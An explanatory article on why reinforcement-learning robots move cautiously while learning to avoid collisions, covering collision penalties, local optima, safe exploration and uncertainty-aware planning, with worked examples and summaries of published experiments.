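# Why reinforcement-learning agents move cautiously while they learn to avoid collisions

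## Learning by trial when a trial can be a crash

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's control program, learns by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for each outcome, and shifts towards the actions that score well, without being told the right action for each situation. When every collision lowers the score, the agent often comes to move slowly, keep its distance or stop, especially while it cannot yet predict what nearby people, vehicles or other robots will do. Some of this caution is a sound response to danger, but some is a failure of learning that persists after the reason for it has gone.

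A small delivery robot has to cross a hospital lobby while people walk through it. The *state* is everything in the lobby that affects what happens next, including the robot's position and speed and where each person is and is heading. The robot has only an *observation* of that state, from a camera and wheel sensors. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, notes that observations can be noisy and partial, and that one image may fit several situations that call for different actions. For example, a person half hidden by a pillar may be waiting or about to step out. An *action* is a command for speed and steering over the next tenth of a second, and the *policy* is the rule that picks an action from what the robot observes.

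The *reward* is the score. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for reaching the far door, loses 1 point per second on the way, and loses 500 points if it hits someone, which also ends the attempt. One attempt is an *episode*. The *return* from time t is the sum of the rewards from then on,

G = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest *expected* return, which means the average over all the ways a crossing could go.

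A small calculation shows how this definition can produce caution. Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1) and a brisk policy crosses in 20 seconds but, on 2 crossings in 100, hits someone ten seconds after setting off. Its expected return is 0.98 × 80 − 0.02 × 510 = 68.2. A policy that takes 30 seconds and never hits anyone earns slightly more, 70, but the brisk policy would earn more if the collision penalty were 400.

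The discount factor, γ, also affects how cautiously an agent moves. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so discounting favours speed. It also limits how far ahead the agent looks, in effect to about two seconds with γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second. A collision five seconds away then counts for less than 8 per cent of its full penalty, so a lobby robot with that setting has little reason to slow down early.

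At the start the agent has no data on these averages and has to estimate them through *exploration*, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. The simplest scheme picks a random action on a fixed share of steps. If that share is one in ten and the robot makes ten decisions a second, it issues about one random command every second, and some of those commands will be full speed towards a visitor. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". Some methods go further and assign the highest possible value to anything the agent has not tried, so that it deliberately favours untried actions.

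### Why avoiding collisions takes data about collisions

An agent can learn its policy directly, by adjusting the policy or its estimates of each action's return as the scores come in. Alternatively, it can learn a model that predicts the results of its actions and use that model to plan. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) took the second approach in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, using a small drone and a radio-controlled car. They assumed that the vehicle's own motion was roughly known and trained a neural network to estimate, from a camera image and a planned sequence of commands, the probability that the sequence would end in a collision. A planner then rates each movement in a fixed set, executes the first step of the best-rated one, takes a new image and repeats.

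Both approaches face the difficulty Kahn and colleagues describe, that a robot must have some collisions to learn how to avoid them. Their predictor learns from stretches of past driving, each labeled "collision" or "no collision". If the lobby robot had 10,000 stretches and none contained a collision, a predictor that always answered "no collision" would fit the data perfectly, and the data would not show where safe driving stops. A robot that learns its policy directly has the same problem, because the penalty changes the policy only after the robot has incurred it. García and Fernández similarly note that, in general, building an accurate model requires exploration, and that aggressive exploration can itself be catastrophic.

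How much harm a robot does while collecting collision data depends on how it collects them. Kahn and colleagues wanted the early collisions to be slow, but they allowed their car to hit things at full speed, and switches on its front registered each impact. With the drone, a human pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm recorded the takeover as a collision. This avoids the crash, but it requires a person to keep watch and trains the predictor partly on the pilot's judgement. These methods would be hard to use in a hospital, where a bump that does a toy car no damage may still knock over a patient on crutches.

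### Safe while learning, good afterwards

A learning robot therefore needs at least two scores. *Safety during learning* measures how few and how mild its collisions are during training. *Final performance* measures how well it does the task after training. In an example with invented figures, two identical robots use different learning methods, and each trains for 1,000 crossings of the same lobby.

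| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions during training | 90 | 2 |
| Fastest impact during training | 1.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| Average crossing time after training | 20 s | 70 s |
| Crossings abandoned, per 1,000 after training | 5 | 200 |
| Collisions, per 1,000 crossings after training | 1 | 1 |

Robot B has a far better training record than Robot A but is a far worse delivery robot. No hospital would have let A train in its lobby. As the last row shows, A ends up crossing the same lobby in 20 seconds, with no more collisions than B has in 70. The lobby therefore doesn't require B's slow pace, and B is still cautious at the end because it failed to learn. The same pace was warranted during the first hundred crossings, when neither robot had good reason to go faster.

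A standard teaching example produces a similar split with two well-known algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. A simulated walker crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 per fall, and takes a random step one time in ten. Q-learning values each move as if the best moves would always follow, so it learns the short route along the edge, where random steps keep sending the walker over. Sarsa includes the random steps in its values and learns a longer route away from the edge. Sarsa scores better during training, but Q-learning's route is better once the walker stops taking random steps. If the share of random steps shrinks gradually, both algorithms end up on the short route. So part of an agent's distance from danger can be a safety margin against its own exploration, and that part should disappear when the agent stops exploring.

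Research has not always separated safety during learning from safety afterwards. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as covering safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", and they observe that most methods that change the agent's objective are designed to produce a safe final policy, with little regard for what happens during learning. They also discuss a 2009 helicopter control competition that ranked entrants on performance after learning. The winning entry started from copies of error-free teacher policies and allowed only slight changes to them. This sped up learning and, as an indirect benefit, reduced damage during it.

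Moving slowly is also different from learning slowly, which means needing many crossings before the policy stops improving. A robot that creeps past people may learn a good deal from each encounter, while one that races across an empty lobby learns nothing about people. Slow driving slows learning only where it keeps the robot away from the situations it most needs data on.

### Too little data, or people who are hard to predict

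A robot may be unsure about a collision because it has too little data, or because the outcome really does vary. García and Fernández call the first "parameter uncertainty" and the second "inherent uncertainty"; the terms used here are *model uncertainty* and *inherent randomness*. Suppose the robot has passed ten people standing by the lobby's coffee stand, and three of them stepped into its path. Its estimate is 30 per cent, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. After 1,000 such encounters, in 300 of which the person stepped into its path, the estimate is still 30 per cent but the standard error has fallen to 1.4 points. The extra data has removed most of the model uncertainty. The inherent randomness in what people do remains, and more encounters of the same kind will not reduce it.

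Caution that comes from model uncertainty should fade as the robot collects data, but caution that comes from inherent randomness may have to remain, as a permanent margin around the coffee stand. What counts as random depends partly on the robot's sensors. A camera sharp enough to show which way a person is facing might split the 30 per cent into one group that almost always steps out and another that almost never does, so what had looked like randomness would turn out to be missing information.

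In a neural network, it is harder to distinguish noise in the data from gaps in what the model has learned. A network can learn to output a variance along with its forecast, but Kahn and colleagues warn that this variance reflects noise in the training data and does not reliably reveal those gaps. A predictor trained on weekday visitors may return a confident forecast the first time someone wheels a bed through the lobby. Such misplaced confidence is more dangerous than excessive uncertainty, which slows the agent down, because it can lead to a collision at speed.

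### How safe exploration became a problem with a name

*Safe exploration* means trying unfamiliar actions to learn while avoiding serious harm. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012), García and Fernández asked how an agent could avoid, or at least minimise, the damage from exploring. They tested a method on tasks that included car parking and helicopter hovering. Their 2015 survey organised the scattered literature by what the designer changes.

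The designer can change the objective. Some methods maximise the worst possible return instead of the average, some subtract a measure of risk, and some maximise return subject to a limit on expected harm. The survey repeats an example from the researcher Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 (plus a small term common to both) and a worst case of 44, while another returns 310 either way. The first policy ranks higher under the usual objective, but the second ranks higher under the worst-case objective because it avoids the bad outcome, and its expected return is only one point lower. The trade-off is usually less favourable. When another researcher, Gaskett, tried a worst-case method in a grid world with a cliff and random disturbances, it proved extremely pessimistic.

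The designer can instead leave the objective alone and change how the agent explores. The agent might start from a teacher's demonstrations, ask a teacher for advice in unfamiliar situations, or weigh a measure of risk when choosing what to try. These methods also have gaps. For example, a robot that learned from demonstrations still has to act in situations that nobody demonstrated. García and Fernández acknowledge that the two approaches overlap, because changing an agent's objective also changes how it explores.

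*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed safe exploration among five practical problems related to accidents in machine learning, and judged it arguably the most studied of the five. Its example was an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper grouped the problem with accidents that happen even though the designer has specified the right objective, because the agent acts on too little data or poor data. For the lobby robot, this means that even a perfectly chosen collision penalty does not prevent the first collision. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, stated that an agent should respect safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation. A later survey by Gu, Yang and colleagues,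 *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, described the study of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms as being in its early stages.

A robot can avoid many real crashes by practising in simulation, and Amodei and colleagues noted that training robots in simulators was already common. This removes much of the dilemma, because a simulated robot can hit ten thousand simulated visitors without hurting anyone while it learns how long it takes to brake and how a person looks to its camera at two metres. But Amodei and colleagues expected that some exploration in the real world would probably always be necessary, since a simulator cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. They suggested learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more conservatively in the real world, so the robot would still move cautiously when it first entered the lobby.

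A robot that moves among people has good reason to keep learning where it works. In simulation, it learns to avoid visitors who walk by a rule that a programmer wrote or fitted to recordings. Real visitors may stop to stare at the robot, or step in front of it to see whether it will brake. The robot has to learn on site how often visitors to a particular lobby do this.

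## What the size of a collision penalty does to the learned behaviour

In the lobby example, raising the collision penalty from 400 to 500 made the slower policy the better one. A large enough penalty can make the robot stop crossing altogether, and the size needed depends on how often the robot crashes when it tries.

### When moving beats staying still

Suppose a robot earns a reward G for reaching its goal, loses a penalty C if it crashes on the way, and scores zero if it stays put. If it crashes on a fraction p of its attempts and otherwise arrives, an attempt earns (1 − p)·G − p·C on average. Moving beats staying still when that figure is above zero, which means

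p < G / (G + C)

With G = 10, the limit is one third when C = 20 and about 1 per cent when C = 1,000. The table compares a beginner that crashes on 30 per cent of its attempts with a trained policy that crashes on 0.5 per cent.

| Penalty C | Moving pays if p is below | Beginner's average per attempt | Trained policy's average per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | +1 | +9.85 |
| 100 | 9% | −23 | +9.45 |
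| 1,000 | 1% | −293 | +4.95 |
| 5,000 | 0.2% | −1,493 | −15.05 |

At a penalty of 20, even the beginner gains a little by moving. At 1,000 it loses 293 points per attempt, so it learns to stay still, although a trained policy would profit from moving under the same penalty. Staying still is then a *local optimum*: it beats every policy close to it but not the best policy overall. At 5,000 the trained policy also loses by moving. If no policy can crash less often than that one, staying still is optimal, and more training will not change it. The robot has learned correctly from a penalty so large that one crash cancels the reward from 500 deliveries. The robot stands at the door in both cases, so they look the same from the outside.

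The beginner gets stuck because its incentive to drive better shrinks as it sets out less often. Suppose it sets out on a fraction q of episodes and stays put on the rest, so that its average return is q·[(1 − p)·G − p·C]. With C = 1,000, the robot can raise this return by setting out less often, which gains 293 points per unit reduction in q, or by crashing less often when it does set out, which gains 1,010·q points per unit reduction in p. Once it sets out on only one episode in a hundred, its incentive to drive better is a hundredth of what it would be if it set out every time. It escapes only if p falls below 1 per cent before q gets close to zero. A larger penalty strengthens both incentives, so it does not reliably produce a better driver.

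*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) defines the usual objective as the expected discounted return, which has no separate term for ignorance. One robot may know from 10,000 crossings that its risk of crashing is 1 per cent, while another has hardly crossed and thinks that 0 and 2 per cent are equally likely. Both face an average risk of 1 per cent, so the objective treats them alike for a single crossing. A beginner under this objective is cautious because its ignorance makes it crash often. Kahn and colleagues added a separate term for uncertainty to make their robots respond to ignorance itself.

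Many robots slow down rather than stop, and a similar calculation applies to them. Suppose the lobby is 20 metres across and the robot loses 1 point each second. Suppose also that the chance of a crash is 1 per cent at 1 metre per second and grows with the square of the speed, as braking distance does. If the robot loses M points in all from a crash (the penalty plus the lost reward), it loses about 20/v + 0.01·v²·M points on average by crossing at speed v. The speed that minimises this loss is the cube root of 1,000/M. That gives 1 metre per second for M = 1,000 and half that for M = 8,000, so an eightfold rise in M halves the speed. If the robot gains 100 points for reaching the door, the expected loss exceeds the gain at every speed once M passes about 37,000. The best speed then drops from 0.3 metres per second straight to zero.

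### Experiments with large and small penalties

Pham and colleagues tested four penalties on a simulated arm with two 10-centimetre links. The arm had to reach a target point without touching a ball-shaped obstacle, and the target and obstacle changed position between episodes. An episode lasted up to 200 steps, or two seconds, and a collision ended it early. On each step the arm lost points in proportion to its distance from the target and gained 2 points if its tip was within 3 centimetres of it. Training ran for 15,000 episodes at each penalty, and the results are averages over three runs.

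At a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. It went quickly to the target and sometimes hit the obstacle on the way, which only started a new episode. At 1,000, it had fewer collisions but stayed near its starting position instead of moving to the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 produced similar rewards, but the arm had half as many collisions at 200.

The threshold roughly explains these results. An arm that spends half an episode on the target collects 200 points. If G is 200 and we ignore the smaller losses for distance, moving is worthwhile at a penalty of 20 even if 90 per cent of attempts end in a collision. At a penalty of 1,000 the limit is 17 per cent, which an untrained arm could easily exceed. An arm that collided less often than that would score more by reaching for the target, so the arm that stayed near the start had probably settled into a local optimum,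 although Pham and colleagues call staying there the optimal strategy.

Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, provide better evidence of a local optimum, because they kept a large penalty and changed how learning began. Their simulated robot arm had to press a button in a box and lost points for touching any other part of the box. They compared their method with Domino, an existing method that trains several policies at once to solve a task in different ways. When they raised the collision penalty sharply, Domino's policies stopped touching anything and earned returns near zero. Their own method first searches over whole smooth movements and keeps the best quarter of those it finds, which make up half of the data in each later round of policy training. With the same penalty, its return also fell, but all its policies pressed the button. Pressing the button was therefore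 still worthwhile, and Domino had failed to find a way to do it.

The way an agent explores can have the same effect as a larger penalty. Braun and colleagues also tried a method that explores by adding random noise to the policy's parameters. Even with the ordinary penalty, the noise made the arm hit the box so often that the final policies tended to leave the button alone. In the formula, the noise raised p but did not change C.

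A penalty doesn't have to make a robot timid. Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024), in *The One RING*, trained a policy to find objects in simulated houses while controlling robot bodies of many shapes. The robot earned 10 points for success and paid 0.01 per step, and in one version it also paid 0.1 for a collision. They tested both versions on 2,000 random bodies in 2,000 scenes:

| | No collision penalty | Penalty of 0.1 |
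|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 7.77% | 4.03% |
| Episodes without a collision | 46.90% | 60.57% |
| Success rate | 67.62% | 66.33% |

The penalty roughly halved the collision rate and lowered the success rate by 1.3 percentage points. Each collision lost the robot only a hundredth of the reward for success, which gave it little incentive to stay still. Before training with the penalty, the policy had also learned from expert routes that kept clear of obstacles. Either fact could explain why the robots kept moving, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

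Collision penalties from different papers are hard to compare by their raw size because their effect depends on the rewards the robot can earn. Braun and colleagues, for example, set a penalty of 100 in a maze task but limited the reward on each step to between −1 and 2, so a collision could never bring a step's reward below −1.

### When a crash is the cheaper choice

If the penalty is too small, the robot may crash on purpose. Designers often charge a robot for every step so that it does not dawdle, and a collision that ends the episode also ends those charges. Suppose the robot pays c points per second, expects to carry on for T more seconds, and has a chance s of reaching the goal in that time. Leaving accidents aside, carrying on is worth s·G − c·T, while crashing at once is worth −C. Crashing is therefore the better choice when

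C < c·T − s·G

With a goal reward of G = 10, a loss of 1 point per second and 60 seconds left, a robot early in training with a 5 per cent chance of arriving scores higher on average by crashing immediately if the penalty is below 59.5 points. A trained robot that is sure to arrive within five seconds scores higher by continuing to the goal, however small the penalty.

Step costs also change the earlier threshold. A robot that stays put for the whole episode now loses c·T points, so moving is the better choice when p is below (G + c·T)/(G + C). In the example with C = 1,000, sixty points of step costs raise the threshold from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent. Step costs make some robots move, but they also raise the smallest penalty that will deter a deliberate crash.

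*Imagined Potential Games* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes both failures in a simulated hallway too narrow for two agents to pass. The learning agent often had to back up to let the other through, but it lost points for moving away from its goal and for using energy. When the collision penalty was too small, the agent collided rather than keep losing points. When the penalty was too large, the agent avoided a wide zone around every obstacle. This zone covered the hallway entrance, so the agent never went in. The paper reports these as experimental observations, without failure rates.

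To stop the deliberate collisions, they guaranteed the agent at least 0.01 points for each step it survived. But the agent could then earn 10 points by standing still for a thousand steps, so this remedy works only if the reward for arriving is much larger than that, as it was in their set-up.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, may have met the same problem with a simulated arm that had to reach past two pillars it could not observe. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and the policy ended up colliding in every training episode unless the reward included an extra penalty for coming close to a pillar. Hao did not test why. If those runs used the default rewards, the penalty for a collision was 0.2 points, the same as for four ordinary steps, so crashing early would have lost fewer points than continuing for the full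 100 steps an episode could last. For the main experiments, Hao let the arm pass through the pillars and penalised it for every step inside one.

With that arrangement, Hao could test whether a larger penalty makes an arm stay further from the pillars. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 5 left the average clearance at about 10 millimetres. A penalty of 10 raised it to 17 millimetres and cut the collision rate from 6.5 to 1 per cent, but only 3 of the 10 training runs produced a clearance above 20 millimetres. An arm that passes 1 centimetre from a pillar incurs the same collision penalty as one that passes 10 centimetres away, while the step cost favours the shorter path. The pillars never drifted more than 15 millimetres from their usual positions, so beyond a certain margin extra clearance brought no benefit, however large the penalty.

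The extra penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar produced an average clearance of 48 millimetres and a path about 19 per cent longer. The detour helped when Hao tested the arms on pillars with a radius of 5.5 centimetres, instead of the 3 centimetres used in training. Arms trained with the proximity penalty reached the goal without a collision 89 per cent of the time, against under 10 per cent for those trained without it. Doubling the penalty, however, stopped 3 of 10 runs from learning to reach the goal. A robot can therefore keep well away from obstacles because of a proximity penalty, even when its collision penalty is small.

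### Waiting that has nothing to do with danger

Some robots wait because of the timing of their rewards. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained a four-legged robot to reach a target between 1 and 5 metres away within six seconds. The robot received its main reward only in the last second, based on how close it was to the target. Throughout the episode it received penalties for motor effort, jerky movements and collisions, which were larger when it walked.

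The robot learned to stand still until the last moment and then run. Its reward came at the same time no matter when it set off, but discounting reduced the weight of later penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps per second, for example, a penalty delayed by four seconds counts for only 13 per cent of its full value. The same arithmetic applies on an empty floor, so the delay is not a sign of hesitation over the terrain, although it might look like one. Rudin and colleagues corrected the behaviour with a small penalty for moving slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from the target.

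Sun and colleagues' agents also got stuck when the energy penalty for a movement exceeded the reward for the progress it made. Giving the agent a desired speed solved this but led to abnormal behaviour in the hallway, where an agent often has to stand still to let another pass. Sun and colleagues instead made the reward for any step towards the goal larger than its energy penalty. A penalty for stalling would cause similar trouble in a hospital lobby, because the robot would be penalised for waiting while a patient went by. A designer can test whether the collision penalty is causing a robot's hesitation by retraining the robot in simulation without that penalty.

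### Getting the robot to move again

When a robot will not move, designers often reward movement or progress. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car-like robot to escape narrow dead ends. It earned 500 points for escaping and lost 100 for a minor collision and 500 for a crash. Ignoring minor collisions, the robot gains more by moving than by staying still under these rewards as long as fewer than half of its attempts end in a crash. They also rewarded the robot at every step for driving and turning, to discourage freezing, and for moving toward the goal.

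Rewarding movement itself can encourage movement that goes nowhere. Under the study's reward formulas, a robot driving at full speed with its wheels fully turned earns about 4.6 points per step, in either direction, before any reward for heading towards the goal. That adds up to almost 2,300 points over a full episode of 500 steps. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the total is worth about 455 points at the start of the episode, close to the 500 for escaping. The trained policy solved more dead ends than the conventional planners it was compared with, so it did not settle for driving back and forth. The same rewards would be riskier in a more open space, where circling is easy.

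A reward for getting closer to the goal is harder to exploit if the robot cannot collect it twice for the same ground. Eftekhar and colleagues paid their robot only when it came closer to the target than at any earlier point in the episode. Hao describes a more general solution, based on a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. The designer gives each state a score Φ, such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward on every step. Without discounting, these terms add up to the difference between the final and initial scores, so driving in a circle earns nothing. The theorem guarantees that this addition leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it can help a robot that is still learning to escape a local optimum, but it won't fix a penalty that makes staying still the best policy.

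Another option is to add a temporary reward. Early in training, Rudin and colleagues rewarded their robot for any movement towards the target. They removed this reward once the main reward reached half its maximum, so the robot could then learn to go round obstacles without losing reward for leaving the straight line.

The threshold also gives a reason to raise the penalty in stages. With G = 10, moving has a positive expected return only while C is below G·(1 − p)/p. That limit is 23 for a robot that crashes on 30 per cent of attempts, 90 at 10 per cent, 490 at 2 per cent and 1,990 at 0.5 per cent. A designer could start with a penalty of about 20 and raise it as the crash rate falls, keeping the expected return from moving positive. The robot would collide more often early in training, while the penalty is low, which is easier to accept in a simulator than in a hospital. The starting penalty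 can also be too low. The arm that Pham and colleagues trained at a penalty of 20 never learned to avoid the obstacle, so its crash rate might never have fallen far enough for the next stage. Methods that adjust the penalty automatically belong to constrained reinforcement learning.

Making the early attempts easier can also keep the crash rate down without lowering the penalty. Xiong and colleagues started their robot in roomier dead ends and narrowed them once it was escaping 60 per cent of the time. A lobby robot could similarly start at night, when the lobby is almost empty, though it would learn little about crowds then.

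## How an uncertain collision forecast lowers speed

A collision penalty slows a robot only to the extent that the robot predicts a collision. If a robot with little data wrongly estimates the chance of a crash as near zero, even a large penalty has little effect. Kahn and colleagues therefore made their robots treat a path as more dangerous when the collision predictor was uncertain about it, so that they would move slowly in unfamiliar surroundings and speed up as they gathered data.

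### From a camera image to a speed

The collision predictor is a small neural network with two layers of 40 units. It takes a camera image and a planned sequence of commands. The drone's images are greyscale and 16 by 16 pixels. The network's output, f, can be any real number, and the *logistic function*, L(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), converts it into a probability. An output of −3 becomes about 5 per cent, 0 becomes 50 per cent and 3 becomes about 95 per cent.

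A single network gives one value of f for any picture, even a picture unlike anything in its training data, and that value does not show how much data supports it. Kahn and colleagues therefore combined bootstrapping and dropout to produce many outputs for the same picture and path, then compared them.

*Bootstrapping* trains several networks on slightly different data. Each network starts from its own random weights and has its own dataset, made by drawing examples at random from the full set, putting each back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. The networks learn to give similar outputs where the robot has plenty of data, because they all train on similar examples. Their outputs spread out where it has only a few examples, because some networks' datasets include none of them.

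*Dropout* switches off a random share of a network's units each time the network runs. Designers normally use it only during training, to keep the network from relying too heavily on particular units. If it stays on after training, the same picture gives a slightly different output on each run, and the spread of those outputs is a measure of uncertainty that takes little computation. Kahn and colleagues added dropout to bootstrapping because a robot has time to run only a few bootstrapped networks, and so few often give an inaccurate estimate of uncertainty. They did not rely on dropout alone because it tends to underestimate uncertainty. Their simulations used 50 networks and switched off 20 per cent of the units, while the real vehicles used 5 networks and switched off 5 per cent.

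The planner combines the outputs into a deliberately pessimistic probability of collision,

P = L(mean of f + λ_STD × standard deviation of f)

The designer chooses λ_STD, and a value of zero makes the planner ignore the uncertainty. A collision at speed v carries a penalty of λ_COLL·v², where λ_COLL is the penalty weight. The penalty grows with the square of the speed, as the energy of an impact does, so halving the speed cuts it to a quarter. The planner multiplies this penalty by P and adds a second penalty for missing a target speed. The drone's planner rated 190 straight flights at various angles and speeds in this way, and the car's planner rated 49 curved paths.

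After each round of driving or flying, the program adds the new data to what it has already collected and retrains the networks. If the new data brings the networks' outputs closer together, their standard deviation shrinks, P usually falls, and faster paths receive a smaller penalty. The program has no separate rule for slowing down in unfamiliar places.

### Why the variance comes before the logistic function

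Kahn and colleagues measure the spread of the raw outputs, before the logistic function turns them into probabilities. Suppose three networks output −12, −8 and −4 for the same path. These outputs differ widely, but they become probabilities of 0.0006, 0.03 and 1.8 per cent, which all look safe. The average of the probabilities is 0.6 per cent, and adding two standard deviations raises it to only 2.3 per cent. The mean of the raw outputs plus two standard deviations is −8 + 2 × 3.3, or about −1.5, which gives a collision probability of 19 per cent.

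The logistic function shrinks differences between outputs that are far from zero. Measuring the spread after applying this function would therefore hide the uncertainty when the average forecast is "no collision", which is when the robot has most reason to go fast.

### A worked example

A simplified version of the cost shows how these parts set a speed. Suppose a drone has a target speed of 1.6 metres per second and pays the square of its deviation from that target, and that the penalty weight is 10. Suppose also that P is the same at every speed, although the real predictor takes the planned velocities as an input. The total cost is

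(v − 1.6)² + 10·P·v²

which is lowest at v = 1.6/(1 + 10P). The table gives the best speed when the mean output is −3 and λ_STD is 2.

| Standard deviation of the outputs | Collision probability P | Best speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 0.19 m/s |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.73 m/s |
| 0 | 5% | 1.09 m/s |

The mean forecast is the same in every row, so the difference in speed comes entirely from model uncertainty. If every network output exactly 1, P would also be 73 per cent and the drone would fly at the same 0.19 metres per second. Someone watching could not tell from its speed whether it had detected an obstacle or lacked data about what was ahead.

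The same formula shows how much of the robot's caution more data can remove. At the lobby's coffee stand, 30 per cent of people step into the robot's path. Suppose that each such step leads to a collision. After 10 encounters, the standard error is 14 percentage points, which corresponds to about 0.69 on the scale of f. P is then 63 per cent and the best speed is 0.22 metres per second. After 1,000 encounters, P is 33 per cent and the best speed is 0.37 metres per second. More data of the same kind can raise the speed only to 0.40 metres per second, because the remaining caution comes from inherent randomness.

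With this penalty, standing still is never the best choice, though it can be with a large fixed penalty. Even when P is 100 per cent, the best speed in the example is 0.15 metres per second, because a collision at very low speed adds almost no penalty, while any forward movement brings the drone closer to its target speed. The drone therefore creeps forward, and if it bumps into something, it adds a labelled collision to its dataset.

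### Results on drones and a car

Kahn and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone, a real drone and a real radio-controlled car. None of the obstacles moved.

| | Simulated drone | Real drone | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| How far ahead it planned | 1.2 s | 1.5 s | 2 s |
| Rounds of training | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Complete runs per setting | 5 | 5 | 2 |
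| Values of λ_STD | 0 and several larger values | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |

The simulated drone had to avoid a cylinder with a radius of 20 centimetres. When it ignored uncertainty, it ended up close to its target speed but collided at high speed during training. Adding the uncertainty term lowered the speed of its training collisions. Larger values of λ_STD also slowed its progress, and at the largest values it never reached the target speed.

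The real drone started with data from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. With λ_STD at 2, it had substantially fewer collisions during training than with λ_STD at 0, especially at higher speeds, but it took longer to approach the target speed and its final performance was worse. In one run that Kahn and colleagues illustrate, the drone flew slowly past the obstacle in the first round, flew faster and hit it in the second, and avoided it at high speed in the third. In the second round, it had sped up before its predictor was accurate enough to make the higher speed safe.

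The car learned from about 15 minutes of driving per run, without any demonstrations. With the uncertainty term, it reached similar speeds and had 13 per cent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, but with only two runs per setting, that difference could easily be chance. The term did not noticeably improve the final planner, which completed almost 70 per cent of attempts without a collision in both versions.

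### Two controls

Kahn and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty term reduces crashes only by making the robot slower everywhere. They replaced the term with a constant in the simulated drone's formula. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and reduced the drone's task performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer but greatly reduced performance. Adding 100 to f pushes P close to 100 per cent for almost any path, open or blocked. The uncertainty term gave a better trade-off between safety and performance, and they conclude that it responded to the drone's surroundings instead of slowing it uniformly.

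They also raised the collision penalty while leaving out the uncertainty term. The larger penalty did not reduce crashes during training and had no significant effect on final performance.

A possible reason is that the planner multiplies the penalty by the predicted chance of a collision, so even a large penalty changes little when an overconfident predictor puts that chance near zero. For the three networks that output −12, −8 and −4, using only their mean gives a P of 0.03 per cent and a best speed of 1.59 metres per second under the simplified cost. Raising the penalty weight from 10 to 1,000 lowers this speed only to 1.20, while leaving the weight at 10 and adding the uncertainty term with λ_STD at 2 lowers it to 0.56.

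These controls are the best evidence that model uncertainty itself made training safer, but Kahn and colleagues ran them only in simulation, with a single obstacle.

### Why the real drone ended up slower

Kahn and colleagues offer two explanations for the real drone's lower final speed. Their planner always chooses the best-scoring path it can currently find and never deliberately explores for a better strategy, so it may have settled into a local optimum. The uncertainty estimates may also have been too high, which would keep the drone slow even where flying faster was safe.

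The drone may also have needed more training. It had only five rounds, and in simulation a larger λ_STD slowed learning. Its speed after five rounds does not show whether it was still improving. Depending on the explanation, the remedy would be more exploration, a better uncertainty estimate or more flights. The experiment had only five runs per setting and did not test longer training, so its results are not enough to distinguish between the explanations.

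### An earlier method with a stopping rule

Kahn's robots became cautious when their networks gave different outputs. *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, 2015) had already described a small car that became cautious when it lacked data, but this car did so by falling back on a rule. It used a laser scanner to drive through buildings without a map. A conventional safe planner treats unseen areas as possibly containing obstacles, and limits speed so that the vehicle can always stop within the clear space in view. In the paper's example, such a planner slows the vehicle from 4 metres per second to 1 before a blind corner. This is often slower than necessary, because most hallways continue round the corner.

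Richter and colleagues estimated the collision risk of each movement from similar examples in simulated hallways, then added the equivalent of five imaginary examples based on stopping distance. The imaginary examples gave no risk if the car could stop in the free space ahead, and some risk if it could not. Suppose the car cannot stop in time and all five count as collisions. If 2 of 100 similar simulated examples were also collisions, the estimated risk is 7/105, or about 7 per cent. With no similar simulated examples, the estimate is 100 per cent. The estimate therefore depends more on stopping distance in less familiar places.

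In 25 random hallway maps, the car drove about 80 per cent faster than the conventional planner, and it had no collisions when the collision penalty was high enough. In one real-world test in a cluttered laboratory, it reached its goal in 11.5 seconds, compared with 23.7 seconds for the conventional planner.

Richter and colleagues also tested the planner in simulation on 25 maps that combined hallways with forest, although its data came only from hallways. It reached the goal every time with the stopping rule, but only 12 per cent of the time without it. Without the rule, and with no data from forests, the planner gave every movement there the same 50 per cent risk. It therefore chose the fastest movement, and the car accelerated until it crashed. Kahn's cost function would have slowed the car even with this uniform risk, because it multiplies the risk by the square of the speed.

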